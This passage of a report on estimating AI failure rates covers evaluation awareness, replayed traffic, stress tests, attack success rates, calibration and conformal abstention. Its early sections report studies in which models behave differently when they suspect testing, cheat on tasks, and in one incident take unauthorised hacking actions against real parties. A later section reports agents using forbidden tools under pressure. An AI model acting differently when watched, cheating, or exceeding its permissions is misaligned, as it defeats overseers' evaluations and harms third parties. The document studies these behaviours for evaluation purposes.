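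deVadoss proposes sealed audits as a remedy. Before the system goes into use, the auditor chooses at random which real uses to check and publishes an encrypted record of the choice. The auditor judges the outputs afterwards and then reveals the record, which proves that nobody changed the selection. Since the audited cases are ordinary uses, the system has nothing to recognise, and a system with a true rate of 6% passes only 0.2% of the time. But the failures in a sealed audit happen to real users, so it cannot replace tests before release.

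These calculations are about an invented system, but experiments show that real models can easily tell tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. In each of six groups of conventional tests, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Typical clues were exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py.

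Without being asked, models also raise the possibility that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic also looked for awareness inside the model, using a judge that reviews readings of its internal activations. In 43% of audit transcripts, the judge connected an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models (quoted in cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026).

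Neither percentage shows how far off a measured failure rate is, because a model might suspect a test and behave exactly as it otherwise would, and cheema objects that Anthropic reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect. Suspicion does weaken the evidence from a clean result. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to 1,000 prompts but suspects a test on 960 of them. An auditor who distrusts those 960 has 40 trials left, and the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers rises from 0.3% to 7.2%, even if the 40 are typical of real use.

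To measure how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that belief. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls this result tentative, since it came from a few days' work on one task. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar effect in an older experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model voiced less suspicion and misbehaved more.

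Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' responses to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, and all six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it correctly what the test measured raised its success rate substantially, while a false description lowered it. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. The result for Fable 5.2 may have a similar explanation, since the added line mentioned what the benchmark measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) likewise argues against relying on a single overall rate of awareness, because different interpretations of a test affect behaviour differently.

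A model's bad behaviour can cause harm even when the model believes it is in a test. In a hacking exercise that AISI ran with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

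Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in these investigations, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model so often voiced suspicion that it was being tested.

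### Tests built from real traffic

Making tests indistinguishable from real use would address both the recognition problem and the wrong mix of cases. Williams and colleagues come close by replaying real conversations. They randomly sample recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A judge measures the rate of bad replies, which serves as the forecast, and the same judge measures the rate in real use after release.

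GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three model releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. For kinds of banned content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

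On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, mainly because many rates hardly changed. The worst forecast was 21 times too low. The method predicted that the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 replies per 100,000, but it did so in 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the replay software and the real product. The largest error from using older conversations alone was a factor of about 2.5.

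Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed, and running an unreleased model on live systems would risk causing the harm being studied. The researchers had another model simulate the agent's tool responses. When the simulating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code, and records of past tool responses, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Without those aids, it chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time.

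Outside auditors have no access to a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a set of public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, so old public data gave a rough but usable forecast for fairly frequent kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary chat. If users adopt a new kind of request after release, neither the logs nor WildChat will contain it.

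## Testing under stress

A stress test puts a system under harsher conditions than normal use, such as blurred X-rays or a database that stops responding. Replaying past traffic shows how a system performs on ordinary days, but that traffic may include few of the bad days when most failures happen.

### Four kinds of stress

| Stress | Example | Question that the test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded inputs | A blurred X-ray, or a message full of typing errors | How quickly do the error rates rise as inputs get worse? |
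| Faults in tools or components | A booking tool that reports a change it did not make | Does the system notice the fault and recover? |
| Overload and time pressure | Seven times the usual number of requests | Does the right answer still arrive in time? |
| Deliberate attack | A user who tries to get forbidden help | Can an attacker with a stated amount of skill and effort succeed? |

The severity of stress matters as well as its type, so *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) increases each type of stress in steps, for example by adding more and more irrelevant text to a question.

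### From a stress test to an overall failure rate

A stress test gives a conditional rate, the chance of failure when the stress is present. The overall failure probability also depends on how common each condition is:

P(failure) = Σ P(condition) × P(failure given that condition)

Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 uses normally and in 5% of uses when its database is overloaded, which is the case for 2% of uses. Then

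P(failure) = 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0011

The overload causes about 91% of all failures, so eliminating every failure that occurs in normal conditions would reduce the total by only about 9%.

The stress test measures the 5% failure rate under overload but not the 2% share of uses affected by overload, which matters just as much. The overall failure probability would be 0.035% if overload affected 0.5% of uses and 0.26% if it affected 5%.

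Evaluators can often use logs to estimate the share of uses that occur under stress, without judging any outputs. If 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen uses took place during an overload, the 95% interval for that share is 1.2% to 3.1%. With a 5% failure rate under overload, the overall failure probability is then between 0.07% and 0.16%.

### Is there a law of stress for AI?

Makers of electronics have a way to get from stress to normal use. In accelerated life testing, they run components hot so that they wear out sooner, then convert the result with a known law. For many ageing processes this is the Arrhenius equation:

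Acceleration = e^[(*E* ÷ *k*) × (1/*T*_use − 1/*T*_test)]

Temperatures are in kelvin, *k* is Boltzmann's constant (0.00008617 electronvolts per kelvin), and *E* is the energy barrier for the ageing process. With an *E* of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125°C ages 78 times as fast as one at 55°C, so a 1,000-hour test is equivalent to almost nine years at 55°C. If *E* is actually 0.6, the factor is only 42. The conversion also fails if the heat causes a kind of damage that does not occur in normal use.

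Pan and colleagues describe three ways to accelerate a test of an AI system: run more tasks in the same time, make the inputs harder, or make the environment worse. A failure rate measured by running more tasks applies to normal use without conversion, because software does not wear out and the mix of tasks stays the same. Harder inputs or a worse environment change the failure rate, so to estimate the rate in normal use, the tester needs to know either how common those conditions are or how failures depend on their severity.

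No general law of that kind exists for AI. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) offers a formula in which pressure on an agent grows as the remaining work outstrips the remaining resources, but describes it as a conceptual abstraction, not something to calculate with. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) fits curves that relate a model's accuracy to the amount of reasoning it is allowed. These curves are closer to a usable law, but each type of task needs its own. The straight line used in logit-path extrapolation is another partial law, tested so far on short pieces of code.

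### Degraded X-rays

Even for one program and one task, different stresses can have opposite effects. Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, altered 640 wrist X-rays in various ways and ran a program that looks for fractures of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. Of these images, 295 showed a fracture. The paper's figures imply these error rates:

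| Images | Accuracy | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92% | 9% | 7% |
| Strong blur | 76% | 9% | 36% |
| Strong compression | 86% | 18% | 10% |
| Strongest compression | 77% | 9% | 36% |
| Strongest contrast enhancement | 77% | 46% | 3% |

Blur and contrast enhancement reduced accuracy by about the same amount. But blur caused false alarms, while contrast enhancement, which is meant to make X-rays clearer to people, caused missed fractures.

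When Lin and colleagues pooled most of the altered images, accuracy fell in a nearly straight line as measured image quality fell. This relationship may not apply equally to every kind of stress, because blurred images had 5% to 12% lower accuracy than other altered images of similar quality, and the researchers left contrast enhancement out of the pool. The line also does not show which error rate will rise.

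Flaws that occur naturally are harder to study because there are fewer of them. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* reports that a program for detecting strokes on head scans had a false positive rate of 0.1% on clean scans and 1.2% on scans with artefacts such as streaks. Only 17 scans with artefacts showed a stroke, too few to tell whether the miss rate had changed.

### Medical chatbots

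Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied each in 16 ways, for example by having a relative play down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency. It recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%) and too much in 83 of 128 responses to cases that needed no doctor (65%).

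Leaving out laboratory results and vital signs raised the rate of false alarms from 34% to 95% in the cases that needed no doctor. In the emergencies, the rate of misses fell from 56% to 47%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 52% comes from only four descriptions, two of an asthma attack and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. The chatbot gave 16 responses to each and underrated the emergency in 15, 13, 5 and 0 of them. It underrated none of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, in 128 responses. Pooling the responses to all eight would give a miss rate of 17%, so the 52% depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

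Stress can also reveal differences between models that perform similarly on clean cases. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested seven models on 240 cases, each in a clean and a stressed version. On one clean task, five of the seven got 39 of 40 cases right. In the stressed version of another task, the patient contradicted the medical evidence, for instance by denying drinking when blood tests pointed to it. GPT-5 then abandoned 27% of the answers it had first got right and DeepSeek abandoned 6%, though these percentages represent only nine and two cases. A small model with extra medical training abandoned 50%, compared with 27% for the same model without that training.

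The same stress can affect models in opposite ways. Emotional language lowered GPT-5's score for picking out the relevant facts by 39% and raised Gemini 3 Pro's by 40%. A low rate of changed answers can also mislead, because a model that picks up little of what a patient says will not change its answers in response. A compressed version of the model Qwen abandoned only 5% of its correct answers when patients contradicted the evidence, but its fact-finding score on noisy cases was about a fifth of GPT-5's. Some of that gap may be due to wordiness, because the score also rewards short answers.

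### Agents with faulty tools

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) used a program placed between agents and their tools to delay, corrupt or block the tools' replies. They ran 25 tasks with two open-weight models and three agent frameworks, for a total of 1,350 runs. To choose a realistic mix of faults, they classified 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public software projects.

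With faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but the agents still finished 88% to 97% of their tasks, compared with 95% to 100% without faults. They mostly produced poor work instead of stopping, so an operator who counted only crashes and timeouts would miss most of the damage. The larger model was no more robust to faults than the smaller one.

Rabanser and colleagues found a much smaller effect, with agents keeping at least 81% of their normal success rate when tools failed. The most likely reason is that the faults in their tests often went away after a retry, while 91% of those in Iannillo and colleagues' mix were permanent. Iannillo and colleagues call their mix a stress profile because it reflects how often people report each kind of fault, not how often tools fail in operation. If such faults affected one task in 100, the average score would fall only from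 8.08 to 8.03.

*AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations ten times on each of 12 faults. When a tool failed to run properly, the configurations passed between 8.6 and 10 of the ten tests on average. When the tool ran but returned bad data, the average fell to between 4.2 and 5.2, presumably because a plausible wrong number is harder to notice than an error message.

An agent that acts on bad data may have ignored a warning or never seen one. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave agents false information, such as confirmation of a flight change that had not happened, in 1,191 runs. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in only 17 of these. In the other 27, it appeared afterwards, so the agent needed to check sooner rather than pay more attention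 to what it had already read.

### Overload and deadlines

In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) studied simulated laboratory decisions in which the system rejects a sample if the model's answer comes too late. A small model on one graphics processor delivered 79.2% of its reasoned answers within 45 seconds when handling eight simultaneous requests, but only 1.4% when handling 56, although its total output had tripled. Under the rejection rule, a system this overloaded would accept at most 1.4% of samples, so it would wrongly reject nearly all the good ones and accept almost no bad ones.

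Testers who measure speed and quality separately can overestimate the value of a system that must answer by a deadline. In one experiment with a 2.1-second deadline, late answers were worth about five times as much as those that arrived on time, because the model reasoned longest where its answer mattered most. Multiplying the share of on-time answers by the average value of an answer gave an estimate about twice the value the system delivered.

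Pressure can also make agents less likely to follow rules. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), agents followed fewer constraints when tasks were longer or tools were less reliable. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) found in *PropensityBench* that models chose forbidden tools more often as pressure rose, at rates that varied by model.

### Reviewers under load

Stress on the software can overload the people who check its output. Suppose a clinic uses a program to flag possible fractures in 1,000 wrist X-rays a day. Fifty of the X-rays show a fracture, and the clinic's specialists have time to check 150 flagged images. When the images are clear, the program flags about 114, so the specialists check them all and see about 46 of the fractures. When the images are strongly blurred, it flags about 390. If the specialists check 150 of these in no particular order, they see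 about 17 fractures. The program's miss rate has hardly changed, but the share of fractures that no specialist sees that day has risen from 9% to 65%.

Delays grow well before reviewers reach their limit. In the simplest queueing model, where cases arrive at random and take varying times to review,

Average time from flag to decision = 1 ÷ (cases a reviewer can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour)

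If a reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is 20 minutes when 9 cases arrive per hour and an hour when 11 do.

Hurried reviewers may also accept the machine's answer without checking it carefully. Pan and colleagues list this tendency, known as automation bias, among the conditions that affect whether people catch a failure. In the earlier example of the system with the overloaded database, if reviewers always caught 90% of failures, 0.011% of uses would end in an uncaught failure. If they caught 90% in normal conditions but only 50% during an overload, the figure would be 0.051%, nearly five times as high. A company can measure how often reviewers catch failures by adding known failures to their queue on both quiet and busy days.

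### What attack success rates measure

Testers who attack a model usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals they got the model to meet. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this rate estimates a probability that depends on the set of goals, the definition of success and the attacker's resources. Kaur likewise argues against treating a harm rate as a property of the model alone.

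An attack's measured success rate can depend more on the number of tries than on the method. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first figure was based on the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second was based on a single response. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison does not show which attack is more effective.

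Failure frequency depends on how often people attack as well as on the attack success rate. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a day and each has a 1% chance of success, the operator should expect ten successful attacks a day. But attackers repeat what works and tell others, so the frequency can rise suddenly even if the model doesn't change. Attacks therefore have no stable rate like the 2% of uses that meet an overloaded database.

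Chouldechova and colleagues consider two attack success rates comparable if they estimate the same kind of quantity and both measure it accurately. The number of tries and the definition of success must match, and the requests must actually be harmful. In one set of ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics, they found only one that clearly broke the policy. The judge's error rates must also be the same for both models, but Fiedler's experiments showed that these rates can differ widely.

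### Are stress tests arbitrary?

Testers choose the type and severity of stress, so a critic can argue that they also choose the failure rate. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), for example, sets its level of tool faults at either 0 or 0.2, whatever the rate in real use. The choice also affects how models rank. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that a single kind of change to question wording altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases.

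The best evidence for the objection is a repeat of the ChatGPT Health test on six other models. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reran the four emergency descriptions in several formats. The models underrated the emergencies in 17% of responses in the original format, which requires a single-letter answer, and in 50% when they answered in their own words. All the underrated free-text answers advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the judges scored as less than an emergency. In an earlier experiment with a differently written asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Three models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter and in every run when they wrote freely.

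The objection is right about frequencies, since the 52% does not measure the share of real emergencies that a chatbot misses. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of other tools, found that they underrated 2% to 17% of cases, though the studies defined the error differently.

A stress test can still reveal how a system fails. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested a program on cases based on past triage mistakes. The program rated urgency too low in 25 of 390 trials, all involving the same four cases. In two of those cases, gaps in its medical content kept it from asking necessary questions. The other two described the same symptom, unusual thirst or urination in children, and the program underrated their urgency every time. Its developers can fix both problems without knowing how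 common such patients are. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similarly specific fault in ChatGPT Health. It displayed a crisis-line message in all 16 responses about one patient with suicidal thoughts, but in none of the 16 when the description also included normal laboratory results.

Stress tests can also set an upper bound on the failure rate. If an agent completes 300 tasks during a simulated overload without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate under overload is 1%. If overload affects at most 2% of real uses, failures under overload add at most 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A random sample would need about 15,000 uses to include 300 overloaded ones.

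Such a bound holds only if the simulated stress is at least as damaging as the real one. Pan and colleagues warn that researchers need to check the faults they create against field records before using them to estimate a failure rate. Making the test harsher does not guarantee a safe bound. Strong compression doubled the X-ray program's miss rate from 9% to 18%, but the rate returned to 9% at the strongest setting, so a tester who tried only that setting would have concluded that compression does not cause missed fractures.

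## Systems that report their own uncertainty

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer, and an operator can pass the least confident cases to a person. This reduces errors only if those are the cases the system tends to get wrong and the person does better on them than the system would.

### Calibration and discrimination

If a system is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. It discriminates well if its right answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Testers usually measure discrimination with an AUC, here the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Take two invented systems that each get 900 of 1,000 cases right:

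| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibrated? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 90% | Yes | 0.5 |
| System B | 60% | 55% | No | 1 |

System A's confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. System B's is poorly calibrated, but anyone who notices the pattern can catch every error by checking the answers with confidence below 60%. Rescaling can also fix B's calibration, but it can't give A any discrimination. The newer agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were more like A than older agents were, with better calibration but, on GAIA, no better discrimination.

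### Small scores, serious errors

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

System A has a perfect ECE of zero, but this score is misleading. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) warns that language models can get similarly misleading scores when their confidence scores collapse into a narrow range that happens to match their accuracy.

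ECE also barely registers rare, confident errors. Suppose a system gives 9,900 answers with 90% confidence and gets 90% of them right. It gives another 100 with 99.9% confidence and gets only 80 right. The ECE is 0.01 × 0.199, or about 0.002, which looks excellent. But if an operator let the system act alone above 99% confidence, it would fail one time in five instead of the expected one in 1,000.

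Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, prove that ECE can stay tiny however extreme the overconfidence. They propose a measure that weights each error by how improbable the system said it was:

Calibrated size ratio = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ over wrong answers of [1 ÷ (1 − confidence)]

where *N* is the number of answers. A calibrated system averages 1, and the system above scores about 3. The ratio can depend heavily on one answer, though. A single error at 99.999% confidence would add 10 to it.

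The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. It measures calibration and discrimination together, and lower is better. The system above scores 0.0911. If it had stated 80% confidence on the last 100 answers, matching its accuracy on them, it would have scored 0.0907, so the score hardly distinguishes a dangerously overconfident system from a well-calibrated one.

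When events are rare, a system can get a good Brier score without distinguishing who is at risk. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) explains that forecasting the base rate π for everyone produces a score of π(1 − π), which is 0.0099 at a base rate of 1%. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2018) considers an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance. A forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 400, even though zero means the event is impossible.

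Jewson would replace the Brier score with the likelihood, the probability that the forecasts gave to what actually happened. If even one event with a forecast of zero happens, the likelihood falls to zero. Abandoning the Brier score seems too drastic, since the true probability still gets the best score on average. The trouble is that Jewson's two forecasts differ by only about a millionth of a point. An operator who plans to let a system act alone above some confidence level should measure the error rate above that level directly.

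### Confident errors about Indian law

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, counted confident errors in 60 questions about Indian contract law. In early 2026 they put the questions to three consumer chatbots, which had to give a verdict and a confidence from 1 to 10:

| System | Wrong answers | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | High-confidence error rate |
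|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 15.0% |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% |

All of Meta AI's errors were confident. The confident-error rate divides by all 60 cases, so it depends on both how often a system is wrong and how overconfident it is. A lawyer would rather know what share of the confident answers were wrong. Meta AI's confident-error rate was 31.7%, and the share of its confident answers that were wrong was at least that high, because it gave at most 60 confident answers.

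The samples are small, and the 95% interval for ChatGPT's rate runs from 2.6% to 15.9%. The prompt also told the chatbots to answer like a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict, which John and colleagues acknowledge may have raised the chatbots' confidence. In one case the law was unsettled, which a reliable system should have flagged, but Meta AI treated the question as settled and reported a confidence of 10.

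### When to abstain

In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for deciding when a system should abstain. Let a wrong decision cost 1 and an abstention cost *c*. If the likeliest answer has probability *p*, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so the system should abstain when

1 − *p* > *c*, or *p* < 1 − *c*

When *c* is 0.2, a detector flags cases with more than an 80% chance of being positive, clears those below 20% and refers the rest. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying this rule only requires knowing whether each case's probability is above or below these limits, not its exact value.

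If misses and false alarms have different costs, the same reasoning extends the cost-based threshold to two thresholds. With C_R as the cost of a review,

Clear if *p* < C_R ÷ C_FN

Flag if *p* > 1 − C_R ÷ C_FP

If a miss is 100 times as bad as sending a case to a reviewer, and a false alarm is five times as bad, the detector should clear cases with a probability below 1%, flag those above 80%, and send the rest for review. The comparison has to count the reviewer's mistakes as well as their time.

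A risk-coverage curve shows how a system's error rate changes with the confidence threshold below which it abstains. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes, the tester ranks cases from most to least confident. At each point in the ranking, the tester plots the error rate among the cases accepted so far (the risk) against their share of all cases (the coverage). A flat curve means that abstaining on the least confident cases doesn't lower the error rate.

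Many papers summarise the curve by the area under it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this gives confident errors too much weight. When 1,000 cases are ranked by confidence, an error at the top adds about 11 times as much to the area as one in the middle. They divide the errors by all cases instead of only the accepted ones, which reduces the ratio to two. Someone worried about confident errors might prefer the heavier weighting, but a hospital uses one threshold and needs the error rates at that threshold.

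### Which miss rate to report

Suppose a detector would miss 10 of 100 positive cases. It abstains on 15 of the 100, including six that it would have missed, and reviewers miss three of those 15. There are now several candidates for "the" miss rate:

| Figure | Calculation | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detector without abstention | 10 ÷ 100 | 10% |
| Detector on the cases it decides | 4 ÷ 85 | 4.7% |
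| Whole process, including reviewers | (4 + 3) ÷ 100 | 7% |

The main figure should be the 7%, because a missed patient is harmed whether the detector or a reviewer missed them. A developer can also lower the 4.7% by making the detector abstain more. The 4.7% is still worth reporting beside the 7%, together with the share of positives and negatives that the detector refers. If the 100 positives are among 10,000 cases and the detector abstains on 5% of the negatives, reviewers have to find the 15 positives among 510 referred cases. Only a test with reviewers can show whether they miss three under those conditions.

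### Conformal prediction

Chow's rule relies on good probabilities. Conformal prediction, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, gives a guarantee even when the model's probabilities are poor. The split version works like this:

1. Set aside *n* labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Score how badly the model did on each, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct answer.
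3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the score at position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, list every answer whose score is no higher than that one.

The list contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. The proof assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of the *n* old cases and the new one are equally likely. If there are no ties, the new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 ranks, so it is among the lowest *k* with probability *k*/(*n* + 1). With 99 old cases and α at 10%, *k* is 90 and the probability is exactly 90%. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the lists are longer. The system can abstain whenever a list has more than one answer.

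If *k* is larger than *n*, the list has to include every possible answer. Avoiding this takes at least 999 labelled cases for an error rate of 1 in 1,000, and 999,999 for 1 in a million, so the method still needs many labelled cases to show that failures are rare.

Conformal risk control, introduced by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2022, limits other kinds of loss, such as the share of tumours that a program misses in a scan:

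1. Choose a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the system becomes more cautious, and an average limit α.
2. Start with the most cautious setting and relax it as long as (total loss on the *n* labelled cases + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α.
3. Use the most relaxed setting that passes.

The expected loss on the next exchangeable case is then at most α. The added 1 is the largest loss possible on that case. Suppose a clinic wants software to clear healthy mammograms while wrongly clearing at most 2% of cancers. With 499 labelled cancers, the clinic can relax the threshold until the software clears nine of them, because (9 + 1) ÷ 500 is 2%.

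### Where the guarantee gives way

Suppose risk control had set the threshold of the invented bleed detector with a 13% limit on misses. The detector meets the limit on average, but not on blurry scans, where it misses 40% of bleeds. If the share of blurry scans later rises to half, the new scans are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, and the overall miss rate rises to 25%.

Calibrating separately on blurry scans would fix both problems, provided the hospital knows that blur matters and has enough labelled bleeds of each kind. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved that no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual input without further assumptions.

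An average guarantee can be especially misleading when the system abstains. Suppose 90% of a detector's lists contain the correct answer, and half of the lists contain both "bleed" and "no bleed", so they cannot be wrong. All the errors are in the other half, so the detector is wrong in 20% of the cases it decides.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of labelled cases, and a hospital has only one set. With 99 cases and a 90% guarantee, the true coverage is below 90% for about 46% of such sets. A hospital that wants assurance about its own threshold needs a confidence bound as well.

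### Clinical agents that refer doubtful cases

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a confidence bound in this way. In the main tests, a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, questions a simulated patient, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. The same model then sees only the collected evidence, without its own reasoning or diagnosis, and rates whether the evidence is sufficient. The system accepts the half of cases with the highest ratings and refers the others to doctors.

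| Cases | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on accepted half |
|---|---|---|
| 551 common acute conditions | 84.0% | 98.9% |
| 599 with acute abdominal pain | 81.5% | 96.7% |
| 274 from many specialties | 48.2% | 55.5% |

In the first group, the system accepted only three of the 88 wrong diagnoses. When the model instead stated its confidence directly, it assigned either 1.0 or 0.95 to over 60% of cases, so no threshold could separate the most confident half of cases from the rest.

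Before the system is deployed, its accepted diagnoses on labelled local cases must be at least 95% correct by a one-sided Wilson bound. With 150 accepted cases, this allows at most three errors. If neither a single run nor agreement among five runs meets the requirement, doctors review every case. In 200 random splits of each dataset, the false certification rate was at most 3.5%, and the system never passed on the mixed specialties. The splits reuse the same patients, so they don't test how the method would perform at another hospital. With a 98% target, the system referred every case in more than 85% of splits on the first two groups, because even one error in 150 accepted cases fails the requirement.

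The study also counted 85 errors that were referred to doctors, but it did not measure how many the doctors would correct. If they missed a fifth of them, 3.6% of all 551 diagnoses would be wrong, compared with 1.1% of the accepted ones.

### Confidence under shift

Qiu and colleagues also tested the model with evidence missing. Among 181 liver cancer patients, accuracy on the accepted half was 98.9% with full records. It fell to 94.5% without the radiologists' conclusions and to 84.6% without any imaging. Running the model five times did not help, because it often repeated the same mistake.

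A shift in the data can even make a confidence measure rank wrong answers above right ones. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter language model diagnosed rare diseases. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.42 on less rare diseases to 0.73 on ultra-rare ones. The AUC of a confidence measure based on token probabilities fell from 0.79 to 0.36, so a system that abstained on low scores would have been more likely to keep a wrong answer than a right one. The confidence the model stated in words still ranked its answers well. *Toward reliable false discovery rate control in classification problems under distribution shift* describes a chest X-ray program that was right on 84% of test images but wrong on its most confident predictions.

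### Can people handle what the system refers?

The case for letting AI abstain is strongest in breast screening. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) summarises a 2025 *Radiology* paper in which Sarah Verboom and colleagues replayed more than 40,000 Dutch exams, with AI deciding only when it was confident. Radiologists' workload fell by 38%, while the recall and cancer detection rates did not change. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) finds that sorting exams this way can help radiologists even when the AI is no more accurate than they are.

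Showing radiologists how reliable each AI result is may also help. At the Radiological Society of North America's 2026 meeting, Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do presented a system that sorts AI results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases that radiologists should judge for themselves. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a mean sensitivity of 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with ordinary AI and 95% with the new system, though the article's summary gives the last figure as 93%. Specificity did not differ significantly.

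This is promising but preliminary. Hall doesn't report the number of readers or cases, and Bahl calls for larger studies. The negative predictive value without AI was only 66.4%, which implies that roughly half the cases were cancers. In ordinary screening, where radiologists see far more healthy women for each cancer, it would be above 99%.

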